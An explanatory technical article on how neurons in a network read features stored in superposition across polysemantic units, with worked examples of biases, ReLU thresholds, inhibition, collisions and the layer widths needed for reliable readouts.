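# How downstream neurons read superposed features from polysemantic units

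## What a downstream neuron receives from polysemantic units

Each neuron in an artificial neural network turns the numbers it receives from the previous layer into a single number, its activation. Many neurons fire for several unrelated things, which makes it harder for researchers to explain a trained network from its internal computations than if one neuron fired only for cat faces and another only for the fronts of cars. A neuron in the next layer can still respond to just one of these things because of how it combines the activations of several such neurons.

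### Neurons, features and directions

A neuron computes its output in three steps. It multiplies each incoming activation by a weight and adds up the products. To this sum it adds a constant, the bias. Then it applies a nonlinearity, a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line. For incoming activations a₁, …, aₘ, weights w₁, …, wₘ and bias b:

pre-activation: z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₘaₘ + b

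output: ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

ReLU (rectified linear unit), a common nonlinearity, leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron with a bias of −0.4 therefore fires only if its weighted sum exceeds 0.4, so a negative bias acts as a threshold. Every neuron in InceptionV1, the image classifier that *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) analyzes, applies ReLU to a weighted sum plus a bias. Here, "units" are the neurons that supply the activations, and the "downstream neuron" is the neuron that receives them.

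The activations of all the units, listed side by side, form a vector with one coordinate per unit. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "a cat is present". The field has no settled definition of the word, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three working definitions without insisting on any of them. What they do assume is that each feature has a direction: the pattern of unit activations that it produces when it alone is active. When several features are active, their patterns add. With n features of strength f₁, …, fₙ and directions d₁, …, dₙ, the activation vector is

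h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Only this last step, from features to activations, has to be linear. The feature "a cat is present", for example, is a very nonlinear function of the pixels.

The downstream neuron never receives the fs. It receives h. But a weighted sum of a sum splits into parts, one for each feature. If v is the neuron's list of weights, and v·d means multiplying v and d coordinate by coordinate and adding up, then for any chosen feature i

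v·h = fᵢ(v·dᵢ) + the sum over all other features j of fⱼ(v·dⱼ)

A readout is a weighted sum meant to recover the value of one feature. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) calls the first term the signal and the rest cross-talk. The rest is more commonly called interference, and it is what the other active features add to the reading because v·dⱼ is not zero for them.

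### Why one unit is not enough

One unit of InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these have something in common, Olah and colleagues generated images that strongly activate the unit. The images showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no shared property. Such a unit is polysemantic. An activation of 0.8 from it could mean a cat, a car or a bit of both, and no choice of weight on that one connection can resolve the ambiguity. The problem is worse if the downstream neuron is also polysemantic, because with five meanings on each side, a single weight stands for 25 connections between meanings.

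Because a single polysemantic unit is ambiguous, a downstream neuron has to identify a feature from the pattern over several units. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note, gives a small example borrowed from a 1989 paper by Thorpe on neural codes. Each unit in the code responds to a few features of coloured shapes. Units A and B fire together for green, and units D and E fire together for square. A downstream neuron with a weight of 1 on both A and B receives a sum of 2 from green. If A fires without B because of some other feature, the sum is only 1. With a threshold of 1.5, the neuron does not fire in this case.

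### Superposition, sparsity and interference

The idea that it is useful for networks to store features in shared units goes back to Olah and colleagues, who saw a clean car detector in one layer pass its feature to units in the next that mostly seemed to detect dogs. They called this superposition. They hypothesized that spreading a feature over units that mainly serve something else frees units for more important tasks, and that a later layer can still retrieve the feature accurately as long as the features that share the units do not occur together. Their 2020 essay presented its main claims as speculative, and its support for accurate retrieval was the geometric fact that an n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular.

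In current usage, superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. They must overlap because m units allow at most m perpendicular directions. Shi and colleagues also require that there be a single decoder (any procedure that computes feature values from the activations) that recovers every feature to a stated accuracy. Without this requirement, the definition would include features that the network has mixed together so that they can no longer be recovered.

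The smallest instructive case has three features and two units. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use colours. Red gets the direction (1, 0), green (−½, 0.87) and blue (−½, −0.87), so that the three point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. (This layer has no ReLU of its own, so its activations can be negative.) Reading each colour with its own direction as weights gives:

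| Active colours | Activation vector | Red readout | Green readout | Blue readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| red and green | (½, 0.87) | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| red, green and blue | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The −½ entries in the top row are interference, because green and blue are absent but their readouts are not zero. In the middle row, interference halves the readings of the colours that are present. In the bottom row, it cancels all three readings, so white is indistinguishable from black. Different colours can also share a vector at other strengths. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that a dark red (one third red and nothing else) and a salmon pink (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue) both map to (⅓, 0).

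The scheme works again if features are sparse, meaning that only a few of them are active on any one input. If at most two of the three colours are ever present, each vector again corresponds to exactly one colour, but the scheme can no longer represent salmon or white. Elhage and colleagues make the corresponding argument for their toy models, which are small networks trained on artificial features. They split the training error into terms according to how many features are active. As features become sparser, the terms for no active feature and for one active feature dominate. In those cases interference can only disturb the readings of absent features, which are the easiest to repair.

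How large does interference have to be? Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give the lower bound for linear readouts. Scale each readout so that its own feature comes through with weight 1. Then for F features in d dimensions the average squared weight of the other features is at least

(F − d) / (d(F − 1))

For three colours on two units, the bound is ¼, which the triangle meets exactly because every stray weight is −½ and its square is ¼. When features far outnumber units, the bound approaches 1/d, so a typical stray weight is around 1/√d, or 0.1 for 100 units and 0.01 for 10,000. The directions don't need to be specially arranged to come close to the bound. Borobia and colleagues drew them at random and, using the best linear readout, measured an average within 0.05 per cent of it. In a wide layer, one active feature therefore disturbs the reading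 of another only slightly, and interference becomes a problem when many features are active at once.

### Polysemantic units without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about units, and superposition is one explanation of it, though people often treat the two as the same thing. Superposition forces some units to be polysemantic because there are more features than units. But units can also be polysemantic without superposition, and the downstream neuron's task can then be quite different.

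Suppose two units encode two features, with "cat" producing the activations (1, 1) and "car" producing (1, −1). This is a code with one unit per feature, rotated by 45 degrees and rescaled. Both units respond to both features, but the feature directions are perpendicular, so a readout with weights (½, ½) returns 1 for a cat, 0 for a car, and 1 for the two together. The readout needs neither a threshold nor sparse features. Shi and colleagues exclude rotated codes like this one from their definition of superposition for that reason, and Olah calls them a trivial kind of distributed representation.

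A downstream neuron can read a feature exactly even if its direction is not perpendicular to the others. ReLU outputs are never negative, so two features' directions can be perpendicular only if they share no units. Suppose two units respond to "cat" with (2, 1) and to "car" with (1, 2). These directions overlap heavily, but the weights (⅔, −⅓) return 1 for the cat and 0 for the car, because the negative weight on the second unit cancels what the car contributes through the first. Such weights exist for every feature as long as no feature's direction is a weighted sum of the others' directions. When there are more features than units, this cannot be true of every feature, so linear readouts cannot recover all of them exactly.

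Why would a trained network have rotated or mixed codes, given that the ReLU acts on each unit separately and so favours features that line up with single units? Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, gives several reasons:

- Training may settle on a solution that is good without being the tidiest. Chan trained small networks on tasks where one feature per neuron would have been optimal, and many runs got stuck at a low but nonzero error. Wider networks reached zero error and were still polysemantic. Related work that Chan cites traces some of this to chance: the random starting weights happen to assign several features to one unit, and training reinforces the overlap even when there are units to spare.
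- Two features that tend to occur together, or tend to exclude each other, may share a unit that tracks a weighted combination of them.
- The computation itself may call for a mixture. A ReLU layer can approximate the product xy by way of the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, which takes neurons that respond to x + y and to x − y. Someone who varies x and y one at a time will see a neuron that fires for either and call it polysemantic. There are only two features in the problem.

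Chan then describes two possibilities that are harder to reconcile with the view that features are directions. The first is that a network might represent some features nonlinearly. Researchers at the company Conjecture found that multiplying the activations in one layer of InceptionV1 by a constant could change an image's label from "cougar" to "fire screen", although rescaling should not change any feature's direction. If the meaning of a pattern depends on its overall size, then one set of weights and one threshold at best partly describe what a later neuron responds to. Chan warns that the Conjecture result may not carry over to modern language models, which normalise their activations differently. The second possibility is that a network memorises its data in something like a dense binary code, in which no reasonably small set of directions is meaningful. The known constructions of this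 type need extremely large or small weights, and Chan doubts that training would find them.

Chan has not demonstrated polysemanticity without superposition in a real network, and expects superposition to account for a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity researchers observe. Correlated features and mixed computations do little to explain why some language-model neurons fire for things with no conceivable connection. Still, a polysemantic unit is by itself only weak evidence that downstream neurons face interference that a weighted sum alone could not cancel.

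### What the nonlinearity adds

A linear readout of a feature in superposition passes all the interference from other features to the next layer along with the signal. Elhage and colleagues show that in a toy network with no nonlinearity, the error from this interference always equals or exceeds the gain from representing an extra feature, so the network gains nothing by representing more features than it has dimensions. It learns the most important features, one per dimension, and drops the rest.

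Shi and colleagues calculate how much a ReLU improves the readout when two features share a single unit. One feature sets the activation to +1 and the other to −1, and each is active independently with probability p. Applying a ReLU to the activation reads the first feature, and flipping the sign before applying the ReLU reads the second. Both readings are correct unless the two features are active together, when the activation is 0 and neither feature is detected. These readings explain 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99 per cent when p is 0.01. The best linear readout explains 50 per cent, however rare the features are, because it cannot ignore the −1 from the second feature while passing on the +1 from the first. A poor score from a linear probe (a linear readout that a researcher fits to detect a named property) therefore does not show that the feature is absent.

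Negative interference on an absent feature therefore has no effect after a ReLU. In the colour example, the two readings of −½ become zero, and red on its own is recovered exactly at any strength. Removing positive interference also requires a negative bias. If an active feature adds 0.2 to the reading of an absent one, a bias of −0.2 brings that reading down to zero. The bias also lowers the reading of a present feature from 1 to 0.8, which larger weights can correct. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe the same sequence geometrically, with overlap pushing the readings of absent features slightly off zero, a small negative bias moving them below zero, and the ReLU setting them to zero.

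The threshold recovers only whether a feature is present, which Borobia and colleagues distinguish from recovering its numerical value. A linear readout cannot recover the value of every feature when features outnumber dimensions. Comparing the same linear scores with a threshold can still correctly identify whether each feature is present, provided interference never moves a score across the threshold. Interference can also lower a score. When red and green are both active, each scores only ½, so a threshold of 0.6 would miss both. When all three colours are active and cancel to a vector of zeros, no threshold can detect them.

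A downstream neuron has an easier task than the decoders in these examples, which must return every feature at once. It has one output, and errors in reading features it does not use don't affect that output. Shi and colleagues note that a later layer may use a feature without reconstructing its value as accurately as a decoder must.

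## Checking a reading by hand in a small network

When each feature is either present (1) or absent (0) and there are only a few units, you can list every possible input, compute the downstream neuron's output for each, and count the errors.

### Two features on one unit

The smallest case is the code from the previous section with one unit, in which feature 1 raises the activation by 1 and feature 2 lowers it by 1:

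h = f₁ − f₂

One downstream neuron computes ReLU(h) to read feature 1, and another computes ReLU(−h) to read feature 2.

| Active features | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | both readings right |
| feature 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | both readings right |
| feature 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | both readings right |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 | both readings wrong |

The explained variance that Shi and colleagues give for this code follows from the table. If each feature is active independently with probability p, both are active with probability p². Each reading is off by 1 only in that case, so its mean squared error is p². A feature's variance is p(1 − p), so the unexplained share is p²/(p(1 − p)) = p/(1 − p). This is 11 per cent for p = 0.1 and approaches zero as the features become rarer.

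A similar calculation gives the 50 per cent limit for linear readouts. The best linear readout multiplies h by ½ and adds a small constant. For rare features, it is off by about ½ whenever exactly one of the two is active, which happens on a fraction of about 2p of the inputs. The mean squared error is therefore about ¼ × 2p = p/2, or half the variance. As the features become rarer, the error and the variance shrink in roughly the same proportion.

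Sharing the unit between the two features gives a total squared error of 2p². If the unit served feature 1 alone and the network always read feature 2 as absent, the error would be p, so sharing is better when p is below ½. If the network instead used the average value of feature 2, sharing would be better only when p is below ⅓. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on this problem, varying the sparsity of both features and their relative importance. As these varied, the solution changed abruptly from giving the unit to one feature to storing both with opposite signs. Opposite pairs also appear in larger networks. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes networks with a ReLU output, trained to compress and reconstruct correlated features. These networks arranged the features in a circle when the hidden layer was very narrow and in opposite pairs when it was wider.

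The reading gets worse when features vary in strength. When feature 1 is the stronger, ReLU(h) returns the difference between the two features, and different inputs can have the same difference. In an example from *Hidden, Not Deleted* by Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), feature 1 alone at strength 0.3 produces h = 0.3, and so does feature 1 at 0.6 together with feature 2 at 0.3. No readout can return the right strengths for both inputs. They also trained networks in which an opposite pair had to share four hidden units with 14 other features, with each feature present on a tenth of the inputs. In 30 such networks, the output for one member of the pair ranked a random input with the feature above a random input without it about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

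### Six features on four units

A layer with four units, A, B, C and D, has six possible pairs of units, so it can give each of six features its own pair. Each feature adds 1 to both units in its pair and nothing to the others. Suppose the features are things a photograph might show: a cat (AB), a car (AC), a tree (AD), a cup (BC), a boat (BD) and a lamp (CD). Every unit is polysemantic. Unit A, for example, fires for cats, cars and trees.

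A downstream neuron that should respond only to cats can have weights of 1 on A and B, weights of 0 on C and D, and a bias of −1. Its output is then ReLU(A + B − 1). *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) uses the same formula to compute a logical AND. When each input is 0 or 1, the output is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise.

| Active feature | A, B, C, D | A + B | ReLU(A + B − 1) |
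|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| car | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| tree | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| cup | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| boat | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| lamp | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

A car, a tree, a cup and a boat each share one unit with the cat, so each gets half the cat's score, which the threshold of 1 removes. Five more neurons of the same form, one for each of the other pairs of units, read the other five features. If only one feature is present at a time, the six neurons recover all six features exactly from four units.

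If only one feature is active at a time, two units can in principle carry any number of features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives a construction that spaces n directions evenly around a circle and reads each feature with its own direction, a bias and a ReLU. If the directions have length α, the active feature scores α² on its own readout and α² times the cosine of the angle on any other. For the active feature to read 1 and its nearest neighbours 0, α² must be at least 1/(1 − cos(360°/n)), and the bias must be 1 − α². Six features need α² = 2 and a bias of −1, so the active feature scores 2 and its neighbours score 1, as the cat and its partial matches do. A hundred features need α² of about 507 and a bias of about −506. If the active feature is only 0.2 per cent stronger than it should be, both of its neighbours read about 1 instead of 0.

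### Two features at once

If two features are present, their activations add. A car and a cup together give A = 1, B = 1 and C = 2, so A + B = 2 and the cat neuron fires although there is no cat. The next table lists all 15 inputs with two active features. Its last column is for a second cat neuron, which also has a weight of −1 on C and on D.

| Active features | A, B, C, D | ReLU(A + B − 1) | ReLU(A + B − C − D − 1) |
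|---|---|---|---|
| cat, car | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| cat, tree | 2, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| cat, cup | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| cat, boat | 1, 2, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| cat, lamp | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 (missed) |
| car, tree | 2, 0, 1, 1 | 1 (false) | 0 |
| car, cup | 1, 1, 2, 0 | 1 (false) | 0 |
| car, boat | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 (false) | 0 |
| car, lamp | 1, 0, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| tree, cup | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 (false) | 0 |
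| tree, boat | 1, 1, 0, 2 | 1 (false) | 0 |
| tree, lamp | 1, 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| cup, boat | 0, 2, 1, 1 | 1 (false) | 0 |
| cup, lamp | 0, 1, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| boat, lamp | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 |

Without the negative weights, the neuron is right about whether a cat is present on 9 of the 15 inputs. It never misses a cat, but it fires falsely on six inputs. To see why there are six, rewrite the weighted sum in terms of features instead of units:

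A + B = 2·cat + car + tree + cup + boat

Each partial match contributes 1, so any two together contribute 2, the same as a cat. The four partial matches form six such pairs.

Raising the threshold to 2.5 would make the neuron right on 14 of the 15 inputs, but it would no longer fire for a cat alone, which scores 2. If features are sparse, a cat most often appears alone. Samanta and colleagues state the general condition that some threshold separates the inputs perfectly only if every input with the feature scores higher than every input without it. This is because changing a bias moves all scores by the same amount and cannot change their order. Here a cat alone and a car with a cup both score 2, so no threshold can separate them. To do better than any threshold on A + B, the neuron needs different weights. The next section covers where to put the threshold when perfect separation isn't possible.

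### Adding inhibition

A negative weight on a unit is called inhibition, because activity in that unit lowers the downstream neuron's sum. The second cat neuron computes ReLU(A + B − C − D − 1), and it is right on 14 of the 15 inputs as well as on all six single features. Rewritten in terms of features, its weighted sum is

A + B − C − D = 2·cat − 2·lamp

The car, tree, cup and boat have disappeared. Each of them adds 1 through A or B and subtracts 1 through C or D, so they cancel no matter how many of them are present. A threshold can remove one partial match at a time, but when several add up, they reach the same score as the real thing. Inhibition removes them before they can accumulate. (The numbers in front of the features are feature-level weights, which a later section works out for trained networks.)

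Inhibition also makes the neuron's output more accurate. When a cat and a car are both present, the neuron outputs 2 without inhibition, as though there were more cat than usual, and 1 with inhibition. Adler and colleagues found a related use of inhibition in a small trained network, which a later section describes.

Half of the weighted sum is cat − lamp, which corresponds to f₁ − f₂ in the one-unit example. The cat and the lamp therefore form an opposite pair, although no single unit has opposite signs for them and no activation is negative. The other four features also form opposite pairs, since A + C − B − D = 2(car − boat) and A + D − B − C = 2(tree − cup). The sum of all four units is twice the number of active features. Together, the three differences and this count contain all the information that the activations carry about the six features.

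With on/off features and exact arithmetic, the inhibited neuron doesn't need its bias. The four partial matches already contribute nothing, and the bias only lowers the output for a cat from 2 to 1. The bias would matter if activations were slightly inexact, because a neuron without one would then fire on small positive sums.

The drawback of inhibition is that an unrelated feature can silence the neuron when a cat is present. Only the lamp does this in the four-unit code, but the number of such features grows quickly in larger codes. In a code with ten units and 45 features, each again firing one pair, suppose the cat neuron has a weight of 1 on the cat's two units and −1 on the other eight. Sixteen features share one unit with the cat, and their contributions cancel as before. The remaining 28 share none, and each subtracts 2 from the neuron's input, which is enough to silence it when a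 cat is present. If every feature is present on 1 per cent of inputs, at least one of the 28 accompanies about a quarter of all cats, and the neuron misses those cats. Without inhibition, it would detect every cat but would fire falsely on about 1.1 per cent of inputs, slightly more often than cats occur. Which is better depends on whether a miss or a false alarm does the network more harm.

### Inputs that no decoder can separate

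The inhibited neuron gets one of the 15 inputs wrong, a cat with a lamp. This input gives the activations (1, 1, 1, 1), but so do a car with a boat and a tree with a cup, so any decoder must return the same result for all three. Reporting a cat is wrong for two of them, and reporting no cat is wrong for one. No decoder, even one with many layers, can therefore get more than 14 of the 15 inputs right, and the single inhibited neuron reaches that limit. Of the six false alarms without inhibition, four were avoidable, and the other two came from this collision.

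For the same reason, Shi and colleagues give no general guarantee for a decoder of unlimited power. Even that decoder depends on the information still in the activations. Elhage and colleagues describe the problem as one activation vector having several possible reconstructions, which can happen when more features are active than the code allows for.

A decoder could still make a good guess from how often each combination occurs. If cats with lamps were more common than the other two combinations together, it would do better to report a cat whenever it received (1, 1, 1, 1). A single neuron cannot follow this rule without making errors on other inputs. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) lies halfway between car with tree, (2, 0, 1, 1), and cup with boat, (0, 2, 1, 1), so its weighted sum is the average of theirs. A neuron that stays silent on both must therefore also stay silent on (1, 1, 1, 1).

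Collisions of this kind were described long before superposition was studied in trained networks. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in a chapter also called *Distributed Representations*, discuss a code for the position of a dot, with one group of units for horizontal positions and another for vertical ones. A dot activates one unit in each group. Two dots activate two units in each group, and the activations don't determine which horizontal position belongs with which vertical one. They call this the binding problem. If A and B stand for two horizontal positions and C and D for two vertical ones, the car, tree, cup and boat correspond to the four possible dots, and the pair car and boat collides with the pair tree and cup. Using one unit for every combination of positions would solve the problem but require many more units, since the precision of such a code for a dot in a plane grows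 only with the square root of the number of units.

Hinton and colleagues point out a further difficulty that arises even with a single dot. A downstream neuron with weights a, b, c and d and threshold t cannot fire for a car and a boat but not for a tree or a cup. To fire for the car and the boat, it needs a + c > t and b + d > t, so the four weights must add up to more than 2t. To stay silent for the tree and the cup, it needs a + d ≤ t and b + c ≤ t, so the same weights must add up to at most 2t, which contradicts the first requirement. The four activation vectors are all different, so this isn't a collision, and another layer solves it: one neuron fires for the car, a second fires for the boat, and a third adds their outputs. Olah makes a similar point about coloured shapes. If colours and shapes have separate units, a later neuron cannot fire for both black circles and white triangles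 without also firing for white circles or black triangles. It can if each combination of colour and shape has its own unit.

The number of collisions also depends on whether the units have graded activity levels. In the four-unit code, A reaches 2 when two of its features are present, and the 15 two-feature inputs produce 13 different activation vectors. If the units could only be on or off, A would be 1 whether one or two of its features were present. Car with tree, car with lamp and tree with lamp would then all give (1, 0, 1, 1), and the 15 inputs would produce only five different vectors. Hinton and colleagues also observe this with their dots, where graded activity levels let the code tolerate a few features close together, but not many.

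### How often the errors occur

Collisions do no harm if the colliding inputs never occur, and little harm if they are rare. Suppose each of the six features is present independently with probability p. The cat neuron with inhibition never fires falsely, and it misses a cat only when a lamp is also present. The neuron without inhibition never misses a cat, but it fires falsely whenever there is no cat and at least two of the four partial matches are present.

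| Probability of each feature | Cats missed with inhibition | False share of firings without inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 per cent | 32 per cent |
| 0.01 | 1 per cent | 5.5 per cent |

Both neurons' error rates shrink roughly with p², because each error requires two features to be present. When features are common, the neuron without inhibition can't tell whether a cat is present. With any three of the six features present, it fires on all 20 possible combinations, half of which include no cat. The inhibited neuron is still right on 16 of the 20. Hinton and colleagues likewise concluded that a code with broadly tuned, overlapping units works only if the features are relatively sparse.

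Errors depend on how often particular features occur together, as well as on how often each one occurs. Cats and lamps are a poor choice for an opposite pair because photographs of living rooms often contain both. Two features that rarely appear in the same photograph, such as a lamp and a boat, would cause fewer errors at the same overall sparsity. Some evidence suggests that training favours such pairs. Samanta and colleagues trained 1,200 small networks, varying how strongly they kept two chosen features from occurring together, and counted how often the two ended up in nearly opposite directions. This happened in 13 of 240 runs when the features were independent, and in 116 of 240 when the restriction was strongest. The restriction also changed how often each feature occurred, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of occurring together.

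## Setting the threshold and choosing the nonlinearity

In the four-unit code, the cat neuron had few enough partial matches to list. A layer that stores 10,000 features has about 50 million pairs of overlapping directions, and the overlaps that matter change with each input. At this size, it is easier to treat interference as random noise, estimate its typical size, and leave enough room for it between the threshold and the scores the neuron must distinguish.

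### How large the interference is

Suppose a layer of d dimensions stores m features along random directions of length 1, and k of them are active at strength 1 on any one input. As in the colour example, a downstream neuron reads a feature by using that feature's direction as its weights. Every other active feature adds an overlap of about 1/√d, which is as likely to be negative as positive. Positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, so k of them add up to about √k times a single overlap. The interference therefore has a standard deviation of about

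√(k/d)

and roughly follows a normal distribution. With 10 active features and 1,000 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.1. A threshold of ½ is then five standard deviations away from the score of an absent feature (0) and from that of a present one (1), and the neuron fires for an absent feature about once in three million inputs.

The number of stored features, m, does not appear in this formula because only active features disturb a single neuron. But a layer with more features usually has more neurons reading from it, and each one adds another chance of error.

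Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, work out how wide a layer must be for such readings to be reliable. They draw the coordinates of each direction from a normal distribution, which makes its length close to 1. In their analysis, k must count every feature active in the layer, including those that no neuron of interest reads. If the features being read make up a quarter of the active features, the layer must be four times as wide as they alone would require.

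The square-root growth also requires the active features to be chosen independently of the directions. Someone who knows the directions can pick features whose overlaps all have the same sign, which makes the interference grow in proportion to k. A later section covers such attacks.

### Margins

The margin is the distance between the threshold and the score an input would get without interference. For a single feature, that score is 0 when the feature is absent and 1 when it is present. A threshold θ therefore leaves a margin of θ against false alarms and 1 − θ against misses. These margins add up to 1, so raising the threshold gives more protection against false alarms and less against misses.

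To detect a conjunction (AND) of two features, a neuron can use the sum of their directions as its weights. Without interference, its score is the number of these features present (0, 1 or 2), so the threshold θ must lie between 1 and 2. This leaves a margin of θ − 1 against firing when only one feature is present and 2 − θ against missing the pair. When neither is present, the margin is θ, which is large enough that interference rarely makes the neuron fire.

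Detecting a conjunction is considerably harder than detecting a single feature. The two margins still add up to 1, but the interference is √2 times as large because the neuron adds two readings. With 10 active features and 1,000 dimensions, a threshold of 1.5 is only about 3.5 standard deviations from the scores on either side. When exactly one of the two features is present, the neuron fires falsely once in a few thousand inputs.

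### Why the best threshold is above the midpoint

The midpoint treats false alarms and misses alike, but sparse features provide many more opportunities for false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 features are active and one neuron reads each feature, 9,990 neurons could fire falsely and only 10 could miss. The total expected number of errors is smallest when a slight increase in the threshold would prevent exactly as many false alarms as it would add misses. For normally distributed interference, this happens at

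θ = ½ + (k/d) · log((m − k)/k)

where log is the natural logarithm. With 414 dimensions, the best threshold is 0.67. With 1,000 dimensions, it is 0.57, because smaller interference needs less of a correction. If a miss does c times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold should be lower by (k/d) · log c.

The correction makes a large difference in the narrower layer. With 414 dimensions and a threshold of ½, the 10,000 neurons produce about seven false alarms per input and almost no misses. A threshold of ⅔ cuts false alarms to about 0.1 per input and raises misses to about 0.2.

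Li and colleagues derive the required width from the most extreme readings. The largest of N independent, normally distributed values is roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. Call this number a for the active features and b for the inactive ones:

a = √(2 log k) and b = √(2 log(m − k))

For k = 10 and m = 10,000, a is 2.15 and b is 4.29. The threshold has to be above the highest reading of an absent feature and below the lowest reading of a present one:

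θ ≥ b√(k/d) and 1 − θ ≥ a√(k/d)

Adding the two conditions gives d ≥ k(a + b)², or about 414 dimensions, with the threshold at b/(a + b) = ⅔. With the threshold fixed at ½, the first condition alone requires d ≥ 4kb², or about 737 dimensions. Moving the threshold from ½ to ⅔ therefore reduces the required width by more than 40 per cent.

These widths come from formulas that become exact only as k and m/k grow without limit. The largest of 10 normal values is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, rather than the 2.15 used in the formulas, so for small k the formulas overestimate the width needed. The error rate also changes gradually around these widths. At 414 dimensions with the better threshold, about three inputs in ten still produce an error in at least one of the 10,000 neurons.

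### Four width requirements for conjunctions

Li and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a layer with a separate neuron for every pair of features, about 50 million neurons in the example. (The next section covers constructions that share neurons among many conjunctions.) Each neuron outputs 1 or 0. The required width depends on whether the threshold is at the midpoint or at its best value, and on what counts as success. Success can mean that the expected number of wrong outputs per input approaches zero or, less strictly, that the probability of all outputs being right approaches one.

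| Standard | Threshold | Width needed | Limit for very large m | k = 10, m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expected errors approach zero | 1.5 | 8k(a² + b²) | 16k log m | 1,842 |
| expected errors approach zero | best (1.61) | 2k(√2·a + √(a² + b²))² | 4k log m | 1,227 |
| every output right | 1.5 | 4k(a + b)² | 8k log m | 1,658 |
| every output right | best (1.60) | k(3a + b)² | 2k log m | 1,151 |

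The limits in the fourth column apply when m is so large that log k is negligible compared with log m. In the example, log m is only four times log k, so the full formulas apply and the four widths are closer together. If log m and log k are nearly equal, the four requirements coincide at 32k log k.

The last row follows from two conditions. When only one feature of a pair is present, the highest possible score is the highest reading of a present feature plus the highest reading of an absent one, so θ − 1 must be at least (a + b)√(k/d). When both are present, the lowest score is the sum of the two lowest readings of present features, so 2 − θ must be at least 2a√(k/d). Adding these conditions gives d ≥ k(3a + b)², and the threshold is 1.6. It is again above the midpoint because a score with only one feature present includes the reading of an absent feature, and the thousands of absent features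 include more extreme readings than the ten present ones.

The two standards give different widths because different neurons' errors depend on the same readings. In the example, 99,900 neurons have exactly one of their two features present, but their scores are all sums of readings from the same set of 10,000. If the reading for one present feature is unusually high, it raises the scores of all 9,990 neurons that pair that feature with an absent one. Errors therefore tend to occur together, and a rare input with thousands of them can account for most of the average number of errors while nearly every other input has none.

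This also explains the numbers in the table. The highest sum of two shared readings is a + b = 6.44 standard deviations. If the 99,900 sums were independent, the highest would be √2 · √(a² + b²) = 6.79. Keeping these sums within a margin of ½ takes 1,658 and 1,842 dimensions, respectively. The two geometries in the paper's title are the shapes that the pairs of readings fill when plotted, which are a rectangle if the pairs share readings and a disc if the pairs are independent.

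Li and colleagues also give the exact distribution of a single neuron's score, so one can check the example without the large-k formulas. At 1,151 dimensions and a threshold of 1.6, an input produces about 0.9 wrong outputs on average, though most inputs produce none. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 raises the average to about 15.

Other ways of combining features need different widths. A neuron that should fire if either feature is present (OR) needs a threshold between 0 and 1, and it must not fire when both are absent. Because unusually high readings of two absent features can add up, OR needs k(a + 3b)² dimensions, or about 2,256, nearly twice as many as AND. A network with an additional layer could detect each feature separately and combine the resulting zeros and ones exactly, which needs only the 414 dimensions required for single features.

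### What the simulations show

Li and colleagues tested their formulas by sampling the extreme readings directly, which let them simulate layers far too large to build. The tests used between 64 and 1,024 active features, so they don't cover the example with k = 10. At k = 1,024, m was usually k⁴, or about 1.1 trillion features. In one test with these values and 369,072 dimensions, the output was entirely correct on 3,984 of 4,096 draws with the threshold that is best for complete correctness, on 3,912 with the threshold that minimizes the expected number of errors, and on 2 with the midpoint.

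The simulations also show that the simple formulas are rough. For k = 1,024 and m = k⁴, the formula in the last row of the table gives about 355,000 dimensions. With more exact values for the extreme readings, the centre of the transition is at 273,387, where 15 per cent of the simulated draws were entirely correct. To reach 99 per cent, the layer would need to be 1.54 times as wide. For k = 10 and m = 10,000, the same correction moves the centre from 1,151 to about 572 with the best threshold and from 1,658 to about 1,000 with the midpoint. The example correctly shows which threshold is better and why, but its widths are not predictions for a layer of that size.

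Another simulation used the midpoint threshold and m = k⁶⁴, which is more features than any network could have. All 4,096 draws were entirely correct, although the exact formula gives an expected 2.8 × 10¹⁹ errors per draw. A sample average can therefore miss rare batches of errors. By contrast, at the centre of the transition for k = 1,024 and m = k⁴, 85 per cent of draws had at least one wrong output, but the expected fraction of wrong outputs was only 7 × 10⁻²². Accuracy averaged over neurons would look perfect in both cases, so it is a poor guide to whether the next layer receives a correct set of outputs.

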